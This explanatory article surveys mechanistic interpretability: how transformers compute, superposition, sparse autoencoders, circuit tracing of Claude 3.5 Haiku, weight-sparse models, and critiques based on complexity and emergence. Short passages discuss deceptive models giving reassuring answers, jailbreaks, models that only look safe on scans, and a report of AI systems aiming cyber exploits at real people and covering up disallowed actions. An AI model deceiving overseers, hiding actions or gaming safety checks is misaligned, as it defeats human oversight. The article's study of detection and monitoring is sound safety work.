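# Mechanistic interpretability: whether reverse-engineering neural networks can make AI systems understood, controlled and reliable

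## How a language model computes, and what it means to reverse-engineer it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the internal computations that cause it. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines it as reverse-engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that people can understand. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a network computes. Much of the work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

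The field exists because nobody writes these networks by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random weights, feed the network text, and have it guess the next word. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field.

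Researchers disagree about how much reverse engineering can help. Some expect it to make AI systems understandable enough to control. Others think large networks are too complex for any explanation a person could grasp, and a third group would settle for partial understanding that helps with particular safety tasks. Who is right depends a good deal on how a language model processes text.

### One token through a transformer

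A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most current models use a design called the transformer. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the example "So long and thanks for", and the token to track is the last one, "for".

The model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. When it reads the token "for", it looks up that token's list and, in the simplest design, adds a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum starts the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, each token's stream has 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation.

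The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Both parts compute something from the stream and add the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the starting list plus everything that earlier layers have added, so information stays in the stream until a later part cancels it by adding its negative.

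Attention moves information between tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken; change "tired" to "wide" and it means the road. A model that has read only as far as "it" needs information about both. An attention head supplies it in these steps:

1. From the stream of the current token, the head computes a short list called a query. From the stream of each token so far, the current one included, it computes a key and a value.
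2. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token, which the head divides by the square root of the key's length to keep the scores in a manageable range.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one.
4. The head sums the values in those proportions, converts the result to the length of the residual stream and adds it to the current token's stream.

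If "chicken" gets a share of 0.6 and "road" 0.3, the head writes mostly information about the chicken into the stream of "it". Each layer runs several heads in parallel. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate weights determine which tokens a head draws from (queries and keys) and what information it moves (values), so a researcher can study the two separately. Attention is the only step at which one token's stream affects another's.

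The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (1, 0.5), and a neuron has input weights (2, −1). The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. The ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive, so 1.5 is the neuron's activation, the number it produces for this token. If the neuron's output vector is (0, 3), the neuron adds 1.5 × (0, 3) = (0, 4.5) to the stream, which becomes (1, 5). If the stream had been (0, 1), the weighted sum would have been −1, the ReLU would have turned it into 0, and the neuron would have added nothing.

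A real MLP does this for thousands of neurons at once. Jurafsky and Martin write the whole step as ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the stream, W₁ holds all the input weights, W₂ holds all the output vectors, and b₁ and b₂ are constants that the toy example leaves out. The original 2017 transformer had a stream of 512 numbers and 2,048 neurons per layer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 116.8 billion weights, and uses about 5.1 billion of those weights for any one token.

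After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's stream by one more table of weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 44, 33, 15 and 8 per cent. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the program always takes the most likely token, it picks "all" every time, but if it samples, it picks "the" in about a third of runs. Sampling, with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, is therefore one source of variation in what a model writes.

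### Why having every weight is not the same as understanding

A researcher with full access to a model can read every weight and record every activation on any prompt. Quanta Magazine notes that any neuroscientist would envy this much data. Yet the researcher may still be unable to predict how the model will respond to the next prompt.

Early papers explained this by comparing neural networks to compiled software. Programmers write source code with named variables and steps that a reader can follow. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long list of machine instructions without those names. Someone who has only the binary has every instruction but may still have no idea what the program is for. Reverse engineers work backwards from the binary to find out. Olah applies the comparison to neural networks in a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable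 Bases*. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the contents of memory at a given moment, and a neuron, or a direction among neurons, to a variable.

Olah's example is the instruction y = x + 5, which a reader can't interpret without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, the weight of 2 in the toy neuron above connects the first number of the stream to the neuron, so nobody can interpret the weight without knowing what that number stands for. The number doesn't have to stand for anything. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated every table of weights that reads from or writes to it to match, each number in the stream would change but the model would behave identically.

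Even thorough testing covers only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens. Olah argues for studying the weights because, however many there are, they are a finite description of what the network does on all of those inputs, just as a program's code is. Given this similarity, Olah expects reverse-engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

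The comparison with software has a weakness, which Olah described in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers turn a goal into source code, which is compiled into a binary, but training turns a goal directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. Someone who reverse-engineers a program therefore knows that a readable version once existed, while someone who reverse-engineers a network can only hope that a readable version is possible.

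Some very small networks can be understood by reading their weights. Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers, so the residual stream runs straight from the embedding to the logits. Multiplying its two tables of weights gives a single table, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next one. Such a model can at best record which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and anyone can look that up in the table. Adding one layer of attention gives the model entries that involve three tokens, which raise the score of token C if token A occurred earlier and the current token is B. But the researchers left MLPs out of these models, partly because they had much less success in understanding MLP neurons, and called this a major weakness of the work.

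### Features and circuits

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Most of the field's vocabulary concerns the first step.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, a list of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed proportion among the numbers. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the list for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", is close to the list for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. If features work this way in general, we can write any list of activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied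 by some amount.

Nobody has a fully satisfying definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is a feature, although it looks like an arbitrary mixture of two features. Requiring that people be able to name a feature rules out properties for which they have no concept. Olah leans towards defining features as the independent units that a network's representation decomposes into, or as the things that would ideally each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons.

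A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that carry out an identifiable computation. One small circuit is the attention head that uses the current token B to find an earlier token A and then raises the score of C. Larger circuits run through several layers.

Some neurons stand for one feature. Researchers have found neurons in image models that react to curves, or to dog heads, and to little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and this makes a network much harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who knows only that the second neuron is active cannot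 tell which of the four kinds of text the model has come across.

### Superposition, with three features in a plane

One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A calculation in two dimensions shows how this could work.

Two numbers can store two features as directions at right angles, and neither feature then affects the reading of the other. A third fits if the three features use arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Adding the arrows of the active features gives the stored point. Multiplying that point by one feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the products reads that feature back.

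Suppose only the first feature is active, so the stored point is (1, 0). The first feature reads correctly as 1, but the other two each read as −0.5 when they should be 0. A ReLU fixes this by turning negative numbers into zero, so all three feature values (1, 0, 0) are recovered from two stored numbers.

Features are read back incorrectly when two are active together. If the first and second are both at full strength, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are at full strength, the arrows cancel and the stored point is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. How much these errors matter depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to more than half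 if each feature is active half the time.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks learn to do this by themselves. They gave a network five features of varying importance and two dimensions to store them in, and trained it to reproduce its input. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, with some overlap. A version without the ReLU never did so, because storing more features than it has dimensions never helps a purely linear network. Elhage and colleagues remark that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, the one above. A high-dimensional space has much more room, because it contains a great many directions that are almost at right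 angles to each other.

"Toy Models of Superposition" studied tiny networks trained on artificial data, and it says that what carries over to real networks is very unclear. Researchers still dispute how well superposition describes large models.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. Bricken and colleagues give a small example. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four possible situations, A to D, which are equally common and exclude each other. Each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right but otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average error (in the usual logarithmic measure) is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces error, so it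 favours the neuron with two meanings. No method could separate A from B using this neuron's output, which is the same for both, whereas a suitable method could separate the features in the triangle.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a model stores its features in superposition, researchers need a way to find the features' directions. The most widely used tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

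An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes a strength fᵢ for every feature on its list, with a weighted sum and a ReLU, much as an MLP neuron does. The decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a very large number of recorded activations:

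‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features the SAE uses. The researcher sets λ, which determines how much the penalty counts relative to the error. With λ at zero, the SAE can rebuild the activations in countless ways, most of them meaningless. If λ is too high, the loss is lowest when every feature is off.

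The triangle shows why the penalty might lead to the right directions. The second feature alone produces the point (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE whose list consists of the horizontal and vertical directions can rebuild this point exactly with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty applies to a total strength of 1.37. An SAE whose list contains the three arrows also rebuilds it exactly, but with one feature at strength 1. As long as features rarely occur together, the list of arrows results in a lower penalty.

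Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activations recorded from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Each SAE produced a list of between 512 and 131,072 features. The training objective doesn't measure whether a person can understand a feature or how the feature affects the model's output, so they proposed three tests for a list: people should be able to describe when each feature is active, the feature's effect on the rest of the model should fit that description, and the features together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

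### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

An SAE begins with the network and asks which features are in it. Other methods begin with a question the researcher already has.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model does not necessarily use it. The slides of CS221M, a Stanford course on interpretability, illustrate this with a professor who plots students' average grades against the number of assignments they turned in and draws the line that best separates those who passed the final from those who failed. The professor may be able to predict results well from the line, but cannot learn from it how to help a student pass.

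Ablation means switching off a component inside a model to see how the model's output changes. In an example from the course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025), a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "35" as the continuation of "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". Setting one component's output to zero lowers that probability to 0.15. A drop like this can show that the component matters for that output on that prompt. A small drop is harder to interpret, because researchers have seen other components compensate for one they had switched off.

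Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The war lasted from 1701 to 17", records one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the same sentence with 1732 in place of 1701. If the output shifts towards years that suit 1701, the component carries information about the starting year. Ablation would show only that the component does something useful.

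Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations while it runs. A common method is to average the activations over texts that show some quality, subtract the average over texts that lack it, and use the result as the direction to add. If the behaviour changes as intended, that direction can influence it. Researchers need ablation or patching to test whether the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes.

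### Four aims that are easy to run together

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. This definition is convenient, and it includes several aims. Suppose an assistant tends to agree with users when they are wrong.

Explaining the behaviour means naming the internal parts that produce the agreement and describing how they do it. The measure of success is faithfulness, or how closely the explanation matches what the network computes, and an explanation can sound sensible without being faithful.

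Predicting the assistant's behavior means forecasting when it will agree, including on questions nobody has asked it yet. An explanation may help, but so may a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. Someone who has tried ten thousand prompts may predict the response to the next one quite well without looking inside the model. And a faithful explanation of why the assistant gave way over a historical date may not help predict what it does with a medical question, because other parts of the network could be involved.

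Detecting a problem means flagging when the assistant agrees with something that, judging by its activations, it represents as false. A good detector misses few of these cases and raises few false alarms. A probe can meet both standards even if its maker doesn't know what produces the agreement.

Changing the model means reducing its false agreement while leaving its other abilities intact. Further training or steering can do this. A researcher who subtracts a direction and sees false agreement fall has changed the model, but may not understand any better why it agreed.

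## The case that neural networks can be reverse-engineered

Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can say precisely why a model does what it does. When a language model summarises a financial document and gets one figure wrong, its developers have no hand-written instructions they can check to find out why.

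The risks that concern Amodei include misuse and misalignment, in which a model acts in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Developers can ask a model about its aims, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers, and Amodei compares this with asking people whether they are terrorists. To prevent misuse, developers can filter a model's answers, but they learn of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) only when somebody finds one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to identify its dangerous knowledge and block all jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also keeps models out of some work, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

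Amodei wrote in the 2025 essay that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world settings. That claim is now out of date. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. If anything, this helps Amodei's case, because investigators now need to know why a model acted as it did.

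Amodei wants an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again to see whether the training worked, much as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. Amodei says developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results. Doing so could produce a model that only looks safe on the scan, and developers would lose their independent check.

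The essay describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Amodei bet strongly that the scanner would exist within five to ten years, and hoped that a version could reliably detect most problems by 2027. But he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The essay proposes gaining time through more research, rules that make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips.

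None of this shows that anyone can build the scanner. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives some reasons to think it can be built, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a financial interest in the answer. Biologists have learned a great deal about very complex systems from imperfect measurements, while researchers who study a neural network can record everything in it and rerun any experiment as often as they like. The field is also small, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers worldwide by Goodfire's guess in 2025. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can be explained.

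### Explanations that are already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a more philosophical argument in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the idea that understanding something partly means compressing it. One equation and the starting conditions can replace thousands of recorded positions of an idealised pendulum, but random noise has no such shorter description.

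If a network does well on data it wasn't trained on, it must have learned regularities, and these leave structure inside it. A network trained on random data can only memorise it, because there are no regularities to learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the internal computations of a network that generalises already amount to an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis.

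On this view, an explanation can predict every output and still be wrong. One program might multiply 7 by 8 by adding 7 eight times, while another looks up the answer in a table. Both print 56, but a description of how the first works would be wrong about the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match at each layer.

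To count as mechanistic interpretability under their definition, an explanation must have four properties:

- It is model-level. It covers the network that turns text into probabilities, and leaves out the rest of the chatbot, such as its sampling method and search tools.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" names a cause, but there is no aether.
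- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it follows the process step by step without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A mechanism for the same fact is that heated atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the spacing between them and lengthens the rod.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The ontic requirement is hard to meet because an SAE will produce features for any activations it is trained on. A researcher has to show that the model itself uses them. To address this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody has seen, because theories about electrons predict so much that it would be a miracle if electrons did not exist. Likewise, if an explanation keeps predicting a network's activations at every layer, and experiments on those activations come out as expected,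 it is probably close to the truth.

This is a good reason to expect structure in a successful network, but people may not be able to follow that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes rely on memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics". Models could also use alien concepts, which matter to their computation but which people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. The field has to assume that such concepts are rare or unimportant, an assumption Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for a model's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, and say that researchers should consider changing course if the weak form turns out to be false.

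They concede other limits too. How precise an explanation should be depends on its use, since a safety guarantee requires more precision than a rough attempt at steering. Every method rests on theoretical assumptions. Training an SAE, for example, assumes that features are rarely active and correspond to directions. Explaining one network may not explain a system in which several models work together. Even a correct low-level account might not yield higher-level explanations, just as physicists do not know in general whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics.

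### Tracing a circuit

The optimists' most detailed evidence from a commercial model is in two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a four-step method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models.

1. Replace the MLPs. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's MLP layers with a small number of active features. An SAE rebuilds a set of activations from those same activations, but a transcoder works out what an MLP will add to the residual stream from what the MLP reads. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.
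2. Build a graph for one prompt. Each active feature is a node, and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another.
3. Prune it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps those with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.
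4. Test it on the original model, by suppressing or activating features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a test on a small 18-layer model, the substitute with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident. For each prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and copy the original model's attention shares. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

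With the attention shares fixed, contributions add up. One feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.4, it contributes 0.8. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.5 and nothing else contributes, "say Austin" receives 1.3, and the researcher knows how much came from each feature.

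### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", and its output would be the same either way.

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote saying "Austin".

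The researchers tested this by suppressing groups of features in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model answered with something other than a capital.

In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must be able to use the state as a middle step.

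The two-step route is only part of the explanation, because the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they studied.

When Haiku was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". A probe would have found this planning only if somebody had thought to look for it. The researchers saw such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

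Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Some of the failures occur because the graphs don't explain attention. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention as well. Error nodes can also hide the computation. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had led the model to refuse. The graphs also show only active features, although a feature that others have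 switched off can matter just as much, as in one circuit involved in hallucinations.

### Training a network to be less tangled

Circuit tracing tries to untangle a network that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks that were less tangled from the start (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, but in these models it connects to a few dozen, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

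The team trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, freezing everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it finds the opening mark, and the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

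Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among a hundred. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction would have been hard to make without knowing the mechanism, and it held on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

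The team worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in gpt-oss-120b. They do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across to the ordinary model, which became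 much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

Sparse training makes it easier to find simple rules for when a weight matters, but most nonzero weights in sparse models still lack one. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for each of a sample of MLP weights, then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule passed if this kept at least three quarters of the weight's effect, if the opposite rule kept no more than a quarter, and if the rule covered at most half of the text. On fresh text, about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, against 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Even when a rule passes, it does not explain what the weight does.

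### What the optimists still have to show

The case holds for the most capable models only if their parts are readable, the explanations are faithful, and the method scales.

Not all optimists agree about which parts of a network are readable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods both assume that ordinary neurons are too tangled to read directly, while Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of them are readable.

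Circuit tracing has been tested most for faithfulness, with mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues used their graphs to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, then switched the first feature off in the real model and compared the results. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs put all the effects in the right order. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The tests behind the case studies were also coarse, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the layer at which the change had the largest effect.

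Scale is the hardest of these requirements. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A trained reader needs an hour or two to understand the graph for a single prompt, before any follow-up tests, and an "MRI for AI" would have to cover behaviour on prompts that nobody has thought of. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety, so finding no problems would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Optimists hope that AI systems will take over much of the reading, and Goodfire already uses AI agents for this kind of research. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately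 or within 18 months.

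## The case that complexity defeats mechanistic explanation

Optimists hope that better methods and AI assistants will let them reverse-engineer the largest models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this is the wrong way to study such models. Their essay appeared in May 2025, a month after Amodei called for an "MRI for AI". Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, is also an author of the 2023 paper that introduced the alternative they recommend. Their argument goes like this:

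1. Capable networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through countless weak, non-linear connections.
2. Scientists rarely get far with such systems by starting from the smallest parts.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers.
4. Edge cases are often where the risks are.
5. More than a decade of interpretability projects has produced almost nothing of lasting value.

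They conclude that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, plan on the assumption that it will not work, and study higher-level representations instead. They do not ask researchers to stop altogether.

Few people would dispute that networks are complex in this sense. A connection is non-linear when the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −1, so its ReLU outputs 0, and two earlier parts of the network can each raise the sum by 1. If only one acts, the output is still 0. If both act, the sum is 1 and the neuron becomes active. A researcher who tested the two parts separately would wrongly conclude that neither affects the neuron.

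### The weather comparison

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and that nobody would try to understand an animal by starting from subatomic particles. These examples are good evidence that the smallest parts are the wrong place to start, but they aren't evidence against mechanisms. Meteorologists explain storms mechanistically, using parts much bigger than molecules. Warm, moist air rises and cools, and its water vapor condenses, which releases heat and makes the air rise further.

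Mechanistic interpretability doesn't have to start from the smallest parts. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) accept that nobody could check GPT-3's 175 billion weights one by one. They reply that researchers look for patterns, each of which may involve many weights and recur across the network. For example, Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features rather than single weights.

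But moving to a larger scale helps only if a simpler description works there. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) contrast molecular dynamics, which tracks the position and momentum of every particle in a liquid, with fluid dynamics, which needs only a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Fluid dynamics can ignore individual molecules because they are alike and follow the same simple rules. Training, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network separately, so averaging over weights might destroy the information that matters. Krakauer and colleagues accept that such systems can still have useful large-scale descriptions, but say that anyone who claims to have found one must show that it works.

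Optimists about mechanistic interpretability can't assume that models can be understood at some level of description, and neither can Hendrycks and Hiscott, who propose studying models at a higher level.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a post by Dmitry Vaintrob, describes how such levels might be arranged. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand by studying its beams and joints, without modelling the crystals in the steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through things like heat and strain. A language model might likewise have low-level mechanisms that link names to facts, and other mechanisms above them that handle grammar or the position of pieces on a chessboard. Deception would be a high-level behaviour, and if only a few such behaviours are active for each token, a monitor could check them with little computation, without anyone explaining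 every neuron.

Vaintrob thinks that completely understanding a network at the level of neurons is neither likely nor desirable. He also presents the layered picture as only a "plausible story" and gives it no more than even odds. A plausible story is enough to answer the claim that complexity rules out interpretability, but it doesn't show that language models have this layered structure.

### Emergence

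Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to emergence, in which a complex system has properties that its parts lack on their own. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument. No single neuron or layer can recognise cats, so the ability belongs to the network as a whole, and Havlík holds that nobody can derive such large-scale behaviour from the neurons' activity.

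Part of Havlík's evidence is that networks are sensitive to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict which network a training run will produce, but a much weaker reason to doubt that researchers can explain the trained network, because its weights no longer change.

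The same goes for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Some of these jumps become gradual when researchers score the answers on a finer scale. Even if the jump is real and nobody predicted it, researchers may still be able to find out how the largest model adds.

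Krakauer and colleagues think most writing on language models uses the word "emergence" too loosely. They prefer to say that a system has emergent properties only if a shorter, coarser description of it still predicts what it does. Emergence in this sense would make a model easier to explain. They also ask anyone who claims emergence in a trained system to describe the small-scale mechanisms that produce it, which is roughly what mechanistic interpretability tries to do.

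### Grown, not designed

In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball makes a related argument, writing that neural networks are "not so much designed as they are grown". Like markets and living things, they result from a long search for whatever works, and that search does not favour what people can understand. Ball expects researchers to find some features with no rational explanation, and adds that a network may have no simpler description than its own computation.

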